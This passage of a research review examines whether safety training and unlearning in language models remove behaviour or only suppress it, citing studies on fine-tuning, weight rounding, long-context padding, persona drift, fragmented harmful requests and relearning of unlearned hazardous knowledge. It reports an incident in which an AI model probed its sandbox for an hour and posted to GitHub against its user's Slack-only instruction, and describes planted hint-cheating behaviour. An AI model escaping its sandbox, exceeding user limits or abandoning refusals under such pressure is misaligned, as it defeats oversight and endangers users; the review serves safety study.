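Practising refusals would help whether a model had forgotten what is harmful or had only stopped using that knowledge, so the success of these methods doesn't prove that models forget. Cao and colleagues' probes support the second explanation. Cao and colleagues also found that training on mathematics rarely weakened refusal in released chat models. Alssum and colleagues found a much larger loss, perhaps because their short safety training was unusually fragile.

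### Training to reason

Developers teach models to reason by training them on long worked solutions, called reasoning traces, or by using reinforcement learning. This could weaken refusal, because a model rewarded only for solving problems gets no reward for refusing. It could also strengthen refusal if, as OpenAI reports, reasoning helps models follow safety policies.

None of the studies above ran a clean test, which would measure the same model's refusals just before and just after reasoning training, with no new safety training in between. Their nearest evidence comes from school mathematics, but the results conflict and the solutions are much shorter than modern reasoning traces. Guo, Wu and Yiu mention a "safety tax", citing a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, but that term refers to the reverse effect, in which safety training makes reasoning models worse at reasoning.

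### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason to expect safety training to wear off. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text:

1. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Better prediction therefore means better compression.
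2. A model has limited capacity, so it cannot compress all its training data perfectly.
3. Pretraining data is far larger than safety data, so compressing it well saves far more space overall.
4. Adding a small new dataset makes compression of both older datasets worse. The safety data suffers roughly k times as fast as the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data.

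If a model had 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and, say, one billion tokens of safety training, the ratio between them, k, would be 5,900. Ji and colleagues compare the two kinds of training to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, people fine-tune a chat model without the pretraining data, so the size of that data doesn't directly affect the new training. The theorem also predicts that the model gets worse on both older datasets, so a faster loss of safety is not the same as a return to pretraining behaviour.

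In the first of two tests of this idea, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower error than training the earlier version on the later one's answers. This held for three models and three datasets, but some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A simpler explanation for the result is that the later version had already trained on everything the earlier one had seen.

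Second, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost that safety faster, and ended up less safe. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem, under which a larger safety dataset should make safety more durable. The unsafe examples also taught the models to misbehave, so the experiment cannot show whether harmless training would have the same effect.

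Similar tests on Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters found that larger models lost safety faster at first and then more slowly. TinyLlama showed the same pattern as its pretraining grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. But in Cao and colleagues' tests with harmless data, the larger Qwen3 model ended up complying with fewer harmful requests than the smaller one. Those tests measured the final result rather than the speed of the decline, so both findings could be right.

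Bach and colleagues tested this more directly with harmless data. They fine-tuned models on different fifths of Dolly and measured how far each copy's predictions were from those of the pretrained model and the original chat model. Training on the examples with the largest gradients, which were mostly short answers, damaged safety the most and left the copies closest to the pretrained model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the distance to the pretrained model was 0.51 after training on these examples and 0.68 after training on examples with medium gradients.

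That Llama copy was still much closer to the chat model, at a distance of 0.14, but its ASR had risen from 3.2% to 15.1%. Refusals can evidently weaken long before a model returns to its pretrained behaviour.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) also fits the idea that fine-tuning makes a model drift back towards its pretrained behaviour. Models that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining lost very little safety after fine-tuning on school mathematics, while models with only later safety training lost more. Drift would explain this difference, because the models with safe pretraining would return to safer behaviour. But the extra safety data could also have made the safe behaviour more robust without any drift.

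The theory would be doubtful if models regularly lost their refusals without getting closer to their pretrained versions, or became more harmful than those versions after harmless training. Some results already fit it poorly. Gemma-3-4B became more cautious in English after most of Hawkins and colleagues' harmless training runs in other languages. Cao and colleagues' Llama model stopped refusing to plan a bank robbery but still answered as an assistant. A much better test would measure both refusals and the distance to the pretrained model after each stage of a long training sequence.

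## Can a long conversation or document have the same effect without changing the weights?

A long conversation or document can make a model behave less safely without any change to its weights, but length alone usually has little effect. Most models still refuse an explicit harmful request inside a very long text. Safe behaviour weakens much more when a user keeps pressing the model, when its earlier replies were unsafe, or when it has to infer a harmful aim that isn't stated.

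### How context can change behaviour

A model's context is all the text it reads before it writes a reply, including instructions, documents, the user's messages and its own earlier answers. Safety training may not carry over fully to long contexts if developers do most of it on short prompts, but few developers publish enough detail to check whether they do this for chat models. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports that developers train safety classifiers, separate models that scan text for harmful content, almost entirely on short text.

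A long text also competes with a harmful request for the model's attention. When a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a share of attention, and the shares add up to one. If token i has a relevance score sᵢ, its share is

exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum covers all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, and each counts 100 times as much as an ordinary token. In a text of 250 tokens, the request gets 5,000 / 5,200 of the attention, or 96%. In a text of 32,000 tokens, it gets 14%.

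Chen and colleagues measured this dilution in classifiers by hiding an unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increasing the total length from about 250 words to 32,000. On average, 13 classifiers detected 76.0% of the unsafe passages at the shortest length and 25.1% at the longest. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the text instead, detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Dilution therefore seems to cause most of the loss, although repeating a passage also gives a classifier more chances to detect it. Boosting attention to the passage eightfold in the most relevant parts of six classifiers raised detection by only 6.4 points, so attention may not be the full explanation.

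A model's earlier replies can also influence its later ones, much as the first words of a reply influence the rest of it. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a series of requests from a standard refusal test. The models refused about 90% of requests that came right after a refusal, but about 33% of those that came right after an answer. However, the researchers had placed similar requests next to each other, so a run of mild requests would get a run of answers even if earlier replies had no influence. The pattern weakened when they shuffled the requests, which could be because the earlier replies had mattered or because similar requests were no longer grouped together.

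### Padding an agent's input

Longer contexts make some models refuse more often and others less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. They gave the agents harmful and harmless tasks, with detailed instructions that made the tasks easy, and added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task.

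When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but its results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more as the input approached the model's maximum length.

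Grok refused less often but did not become more harmful, because it had largely lost the ability to complete tasks. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. The best hint that suppressed behaviour returned comes from DeepSeek-V3.1. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it completed more of the harmful tasks, possibly because it refused slightly less.

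The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on the harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles on a related subject, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost performance more slowly when the padding came before the task, which kept the task close to the model's reply. These comparisons use task scores, which don't separate a model's willingness to do harm from its ability to complete any task.

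### Length or a scattered aim?

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request in a long document because the document is long or because the harmful aim is hard to recognise. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* separates these causes in 15 leading models by either stating each of 100 harmful requests in full or splitting it into fragments that the model must combine. The table gives the average share of safe responses.

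| How the aim appears | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three linked fragments | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Splitting up the aim reduced safe responses by 40 to 48 points with no added text, so length does not explain most of this failure. Increasing the length to 64,000 tokens reduced safe responses by 5 points when the text stated the aim and by 12 to 15 points when the model had to infer it.

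The averages combine very different results from individual models. When the aim was stated in full, Gemini-3-flash fell from 100% to 55% at 64,000 tokens, while every other model stayed at 91% or above. With four fragments, GPT-oss-120b fell from 93% to 37%, but Qwen3-next-80b-thinking rose from 29% to 64%.

The models accurately reassembled harmless aims from similar fragments, which suggests that they usually understood the harmful ones too. Giving them more time to reason increased refusals but did not close the gap.

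### Long conversations with people in distress

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave no failure rates, but offered an example in which ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then after many messages gives an answer that breaks its safety rules. The weights do not change during a chat, so "degrade" can only mean that the training has less influence on the replies.

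The table gives the share of appropriate responses that Anthropic reported for its own models in three tests about suicide and self-harm (*Protecting the wellbeing of our users*, 2025). In the last test, the models continued real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly.

| Model | Single high-risk message | Conversation of several turns | Continuing an older model's conversation |
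|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

All three models score almost perfectly on single messages, so that test would miss most of the differences between them. Comparing the columns does not isolate the effect of a longer conversation, because the tests used different prompts and standards. Anthropic explains that a model treats the older replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5's 91% shows that a model can still recover from unsafe earlier replies.

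In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of length. They replayed chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and asked newer models to write the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with a short history and 41.1% of the time when the history included 350 more messages.

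For GPT-5.4, Moore and colleagues also controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. An extra 100 messages still increased delusional replies and reduced attempts to discourage harm, each by about 4 points. They had no clear effect on flattery or on helping the user do harm. Earlier bad replies therefore don't fully explain these changes. But the extra messages also contained more of the user's story, so their content may matter as well as their number.

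*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that had refused at first became much more likely to comply as a simulated user kept pressing for harmful help. Their replies kept getting less safe even though the user's messages generally became safer later on. This fits the idea that earlier concessions encourage later ones, but the paper cautions that accumulated context may not be the only cause.

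OpenAI has since reported improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

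The May update trained ChatGPT to treat earlier messages as evidence of risk, so a long context can also make a model more careful. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user developing psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the situation as a possible mental health problem at the third message and Claude Opus 4.1 at the 21st, while four models never did. The messages became more alarming, so the late changes are probably a response to their content.

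### Drift in a model's persona

Post-training gives a chat model a default persona, usually a helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters moved away from this persona. They took each model's average activations when it answered as itself and subtracted its average activations when it played other characters, such as a ghost or a pirate. This gives a direction, and the model's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is at any moment.

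In conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user, all three models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the model was to the persona, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a steady build-up.

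Drift can make harmful answers more likely. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role and then gave it a harmful request. The model complied more often when the role was further from the assistant, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Preventing the activations from moving too far cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting general ability. But those jailbreaks told the model which role to play, so they are weaker evidence about drift in ordinary conversations.

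Real working sessions can be far longer. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions for *ContextEcho*, mostly of people writing software with AI agents, and stopped them at various points to ask the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. In a new chat, the model might reply that it has no preferences, but late in a session it might choose Python. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant style.

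Ding and colleagues compared each real session with meaningless filler of the same length. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the filler, so length alone cannot explain the change. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect. The drift appeared early and did not grow as sessions continued. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

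The size of the drift is uncertain, because judge models from different families gave opposite signs for the average change across all 57 sessions. The results show that a trained habit can weaken in a long session, but they do not measure refusal of dangerous requests, since stating a favourite programming language is harmless.

### Lost instructions and persistence

A model can also lose track of an instruction in its prompt, which is different from drifting away from its training. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models lost track of instructions to a significant degree within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the growing text drew attention away from them. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over 100 turns, and models told to be cold became warmer. Both changes moved the models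 back towards their default behaviour, which is the opposite of reviving behaviour that fine-tuning suppressed.

A model could therefore become safer if it loses a prompt instruction to be harmful, but less safe if it loses a safety rule that exists only in the prompt. For this reason, the safety prompts that Lyu and colleagues added after fine-tuning might offer less protection late in a long conversation.

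Greater persistence at a task can cause unwanted actions even if a model neither drifts nor forgets anything. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting past a restriction on each attempt. After n independent attempts, its chance of having succeeded at least once is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Its user told it to post some results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction.

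The incident involved conflicting instructions as well as persistence. OpenAI separately found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and that training them to do so helped. It paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

### Starting a fresh conversation

To check whether a long conversation made a model comply with a request, a tester can give the same model the same request in a new conversation. If the model usually refuses there, something in the long conversation's context changed its behaviour. If it complies in both, the long conversation is probably not the cause, and if the model is a modified copy, the change to its weights becomes a more likely explanation. The tester should run both conversations several times, because replies vary by chance.

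A reset removes the whole context at once, so it cannot show which part of it mattered. Changing one part at a time is more informative:

- Replacing the earlier text with filler of the same length tests length alone.
- Keeping the user's messages but replacing unsafe replies with safe ones tests the influence of the model's own replies.
- Repeating the original instruction just before the final request tests whether the model had lost track of it.

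Ding and colleagues restored the usual assistant style in nearly all the models they measured by inserting a reminder of about 78 tokens. But on tests of whether models followed formatting rules, an unrelated control exchange with the same structure worked just as well, so the interruption may have helped more than the reminder's wording.

Testing a chatbot at several points in a conversation shows when its behaviour begins to change. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots' replies to a simulated user who believed the world was a computer simulation. They tested the chatbots at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

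The final request also has to make sense without the earlier conversation. "Now give me the amounts" could be dangerous after a discussion of poisons but is harmless in an empty chat, so a safe reply there would prove nothing. A new chat may also not be empty, because since its May 2026 update ChatGPT can carry short safety notes from one conversation to another in rare, high-risk cases. OpenAI reports that this improved safe responses across conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but again doesn't give the starting rates.

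Compaction, in which software shortens a long session so that it can continue, barely changes drift, so it can't replace a reset. Ding and colleagues found an average change in drift of −0.03 points across 169 compactions. Some compression methods turn the text into internal representations instead of a shorter text, and these methods can themselves weaken refusals. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) suggests that this happens because developers train the compressors to preserve meaning but don't train them to trigger refusals.

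## Does a return prove that the behaviour was only suppressed?

A return proves suppression only if the later change could not have taught the model the behaviour. Rounding the weights meets this condition, but training on examples of the behaviour does not. Training on related text is harder to judge, because it may revive old knowledge, teach new knowledge or do both. The best test is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

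### The argument in four steps

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter novels could continue many passages again after rounding to 4 bits. The argument that they had never lost the text has four steps:

1. The models did not reproduce the passages before rounding, but did so afterwards.
2. To reproduce long passages of a particular novel, a model needs information about them, either in its weights or in its prompt.
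3. Neither the rounding nor the prompts supplied that information.
4. The weights must therefore have held it before rounding, although the models' answers did not show it.

Whether the third step is true depends on the kind of change. Rounding and magnitude pruning use only the model's own weights, not the text of the novels. Merging adds another model's weights and fine-tuning adds new data, so either could supply what was missing.

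Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. If the true year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards would not differ predictably between the two cases. In symbols,

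I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning and U(θ) is the weights after it. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

A basic theorem of information theory then supports the third step. If R is any operation on the weights that does not depend on the answer, then

I(R(U(θ)); Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y).

Rounding a model's weights can remove information about the founding year but not add it. So if a rounded copy answers many questions like this better than chance, the original weights already held some of the answers.

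The theorem would not apply if someone had chosen the rounding to bring the answers back. It might also not apply to GPTQ and AWQ if their sample text contained the forgotten passages.

### Training on related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) made two models forget material about biological and cyber attacks, then tried to revive the knowledge by training them on related text that did not contain the answers. They found public articles on the subjects of 15 test questions and had GPT write paragraphs of general background. After training on these paragraphs, the models answered 70 questions, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The original models scored 5.92 (Zephyr-7B) and 3.69 (Llama-3-8B).

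| Unlearning method | Zephyr-7B, unlearned → relearned | Llama-3-8B, unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 → 6.20 | 2.41 → 4.00 |
| Gradient ascent + training on text to keep | 1.29 → 6.13 | 1.00 → 3.03 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty | 2.19 → 6.14 | 2.61 → 3.93 |
| NPO | 1.29 → 4.97 | 1.38 → 3.47 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 → 5.87 | 1.06 → 3.43 |

Five of the ten relearned models scored higher than their originals. Unless this happened by chance, the paragraphs did more than restore old knowledge. They may also have taught the models to write better answers.

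The same paper's experiment with Harry Potter is more convincing. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on an excerpt from one of the novels until the model had largely memorised it, used unlearning to make the model forget the excerpt, then trained it on general facts about three of the characters. They measured how closely its continuations of 15 passages matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.84 before unlearning. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered it to 0.19, and training on the character facts raised it to 0.78. With NPO, another unlearning method, the score fell to 0.03 and then rose to 0.72. The exact wording of a novel can't be worked out from general facts about its characters, so most of the text must still have been in the weights.

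A toy experiment suggests that related text can do this by reviving a strong link the model had learned. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then made it forget them. They retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model then produced "Mark" next in every test if the original lists had contained the pair seven times, but never if they had contained it only once.

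Less closely related text had a much weaker effect. Lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%. Even 9% is good evidence of suppression, because gibberish could not have taught the model which name came next.

### Comparing with a model that never knew

Training on related questions can improve a model's guesses even if it knows none of the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU questions about invented authors existed. After training on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, the model was significantly more accurate on the remaining questions. The invented authors presumably follow patterns that a model can learn. A rise in an unlearned model's TOFU score after similar training could have the same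 cause.

A control model can show whether later training restored the knowledge or taught it anew. If an unlearned model recovers the knowledge and a model that never had it gains nothing from the same training, the training did not supply it. For a large language model, the ideal control is a version pretrained again without the unwanted text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this computationally infeasible, so most tests use substitutes.

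The control takes much less compute with small image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, about the same as in a control classifier that had never trained on them. They then trained both kinds of classifier on only the other pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% under many of the unlearning methods but stayed at 50% in the control. This is clean evidence that those methods had only suppressed what the classifiers learned, although language models may behave differently.

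*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison. The researchers pretrained some language models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They pretrained another on the full data, then suppressed the dangerous knowledge with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states on unwanted material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats. Harmless training therefore brought back the knowledge only in the model that had once learned it.

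The filtered models could still use dangerous facts when a prompt contained them, so when a model repeats a forbidden fact from a long document, that is not evidence that its weights held the fact.

Even a short prompt could in theory supply the answers. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that places a computed string of 100 tokens before each question. With the string, the model answers about 55% of a 1,300-question test correctly. They calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 needed to encode that many answers. But the attackers computed the string from fewer than ten questions, so it is unlikely to contain the answers to all the others.

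### Splitting the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger avoid pretraining a second model by splitting the facts. They train a model to forget a set of facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. The facts are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so learning some should not help with the rest. If the model recalls the facts it was not retrained on, it must still have held them.

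The tests used Llama-3-8B and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on text to keep, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the same retraining restored accuracy on the facts it left out to at least 88% of the original model's. This held for every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge.

The 88% figure is somewhat too high as a measure of how much knowledge came back, because a model guessing among four answers would score 25% on average. If the original model scored 60%, for example, 88% of that would be a score of about 53%. Counting only accuracy above guessing, 79% of the knowledge would have returned.

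Deeb and Roger checked their method in two ways. First, they applied the retraining to a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. Its accuracy on the birthdays left out of the retraining reached at most 31.2%, not far above guessing. Second, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge was certain to remain in the model. Unlearning lowered its accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised its accuracy on the rest to 83%.

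Ordinary unlearning worked better on birthdays that a model had learned through fine-tuning. After retraining, two of the three methods had a recovery rate below 35%, so accuracy was at most about one in three. Unlearning may have removed some of this knowledge, perhaps because brief fine-tuning stores facts less deeply than pretraining does. TOFU also uses invented facts that models learn through fine-tuning, so tests based on it may overstate how durable unlearning would be for knowledge from pretraining.

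### How fast the behaviour returns

When the later training data contains the behaviour itself, a return doesn't prove that the behaviour was only suppressed, because the model could have learned it from that data. The speed of the return can still be evidence, since a model that kept the mechanisms behind the behaviour should relearn it faster than one that never had them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* makes this comparison, using a model trained on data with the unwanted material filtered out as the baseline.

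Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They pretrained small models on children's stories, some with a plot twist, then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained these models and a control that had never seen a twist to write twists. The table compares the control with two suppressed models that started at the same level.

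| Steps of retraining | Suppressed, higher learning rate | Suppressed, lower learning rate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The suppressed models relearned faster, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so testing only at the end would have missed the difference. The percentages are also uncertain. They all match multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. The training error is better evidence, because in the suppressed models it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

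Deeb and Roger object to tests that report only how many steps a model needs to relearn something, because without a control it is hard to know what counts as fast.

A slow return is harder to interpret, because training can make a model slower to learn a subject than a model that never encountered it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data for models of up to a billion parameters. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also trained some of the models to predict medical text badly. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match the predictions of an unfiltered model. The largest model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering and suppression training. The suppression must have created an obstacle to learning, because needing about 20 times as much text cannot mean that 20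 times as much knowledge was missing.

The speed also depends heavily on the choice of test. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, roughly 3,000 times what Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed. One likely reason is that learning to predict medical text in general is much easier than learning the specific facts in a test.

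### Evidence from inside models

Looking inside a model can show directly whether the mechanism behind an old behaviour is still there. Jain and colleagues trained small models to count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned them to count another. In some of these models, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old ability. The researchers chose neurons whose deletion helped with the old task, but deleting so few could hardly have created the ability to count from nothing. They used the term "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning had added.

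Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in GPT-2 medium, a small language model. They identified weights that make toxic words more likely, then used preference training to make the model less toxic. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but those weights hardly changed. Instead, many tiny changes across the layers together kept the model's internal state away from the region that activates the toxic weights. Multiplying the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten raised the score to 0.458. This shows that the mechanism for producing toxic words had survived, although such a large increase might make an untreated model more toxic too.

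Both studies used small models, and Jain and colleagues' counting task was artificial. Work on newer chat models supports the idea that safety training leaves the mechanisms behind the suppressed behaviour in place, but suggests that the training also reorganises them.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* examines chat models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers collected harmful answers from jailbroken copies and scored each weight's effect on those answers with Wei and colleagues' formula, but kept the sign of W × ∂L/∂W. A negative score means deleting the weight should make the harmful answers less likely. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those also important for ordinary tasks.

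Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the 8-billion-parameter model, greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. Deleting weights chosen using only one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers about other kinds, such as hate speech. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar magnitude did not have this effect.

Part of the reduction came from extra refusals, so the researchers also disabled refusal. The models then often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, which means the deletion had damaged their ability to produce the answers. But they could still recognise these requests and explain why they were dangerous.

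Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to give harmful answers. Much of the underlying knowledge had therefore survived. But the recovery was partial, and some of the new answers were structured like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

The weights behind harmful answers were also easier to separate from those behind ordinary abilities in safety-tuned models than in pretrained ones. Among OLMo-3-7B checkpoints, only those from the preference-training stage onwards allowed the researchers to weaken harmful answers without relying on refusal. Safety training therefore seems to do more than add refusals to an otherwise unchanged model, even though the model can still produce harmful answers.

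### General damage and lost refusals

A compressed model might stop refusing just because compression has damaged it. But damage cannot explain a correct and detailed harmful answer, which requires knowledge and skill. Usable answers are therefore much better evidence of suppression than a fall in refusals like the one in the badly damaged models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned.

Small changes in refusal rates are even weaker evidence that the behaviour was only suppressed, because random errors can also cause them. In Kaya's tests, random errors of the same size as the real rounding error sometimes raised compliance and sometimes lowered it.

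Another objection, which is correct, is that when a model stops refusing, it only reveals an ability that nobody had tried to remove. The behaviour's return then shows that refusal was the only protection, not that an attempt to remove the ability failed.

It may be more useful to ask whether the later change removed the refusals or only suppressed them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning. This suggests that the fine-tuning had only suppressed them, but a proper test would require giving the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse.

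### Partial removal and failed revivals

Removal can also be partial. The answer to a question with two equally likely options contains one bit of information. If someone can get an unlearned model to answer such questions correctly 75% of the time, its weights hold at least 0.19 bits per question on average. A return therefore shows that removal was incomplete, but much of the information may be gone.

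A failed attempt to revive a behaviour does not prove that it was removed, because another method might have worked. Deeb and Roger point out that their own test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the model's weights. Hu and colleagues revived multiple-choice answers in a model unlearned with RMU, but could not get it to complete sentences.

Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to unlearn dangerous biology. After fine-tuning, the models could choose the letter of the right answer about as well as before unlearning. But the models unlearned with NPO did not recover in the same way when they were scored on the probability they assigned to the full text of each answer. The models may have kept the knowledge in a form that only one of the tests could detect, or the fine-tuning may have made them better at choosing letters.

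### Refusals, knowledge and habits

A return is most useful as evidence of suppression when what returns is specific knowledge. A long passage or a set of unguessable facts contains too much information to return by accident, so its return after rounding, pruning or unrelated training is strong evidence that the weights still held it. One example is the rise from 21% to 83% of the unwanted knowledge after 4-bit rounding.

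For harmful requests, the argument shows that the ability survived, which was already likely, but it cannot show why the refusals disappeared. The same holds even if models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, as Ji and colleagues suggest, because some trace of an old behaviour must remain for a model to return to it without being taught it again.

Habits are the hardest case to judge, because many are simple enough for a model to relearn quickly. The return of censorship in the 8-bit copy of R1 1776 is fairly good evidence of suppression, since the censorship covered many specific topics and rounding the weights carries no information about which topics to censor. Cheating by following a hint is much simpler, and the model that He and colleagues studied sometimes did it even before they trained it to cheat. If a later change made the repaired model cheat more often, the planted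 habit might have survived the repair, or the model might just be going back to how it behaved before that training.

To check whether the planted habit survived the repair training, a tester could take a copy of the model that never learned the habit, give it the same repair training, and then make the same later change to both models. If cheating rises by the same amount in both, its return in the original model is not evidence that the habit survived.

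## Which ways of training last through later changes?

Protection lasts longest when a model never learns the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, but this requires pretraining a new model. Several methods for already trained models have held up well against one kind of later change. Few have been tested against a second kind, and a method that still works after rounding the model's weights may fail after further training.

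### Two planted behaviours

He et al. made the most direct comparison. They planted an unwanted behaviour in a model, used several methods to train that behaviour away, and then trained the model further to see whether it came back.

The first model organism, which cheats by following hints, was trained on 2,000 questions with written-out reasoning. In 80% of them, a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the reasoning broke off partway through, mentioned the hint and adopted its answer.

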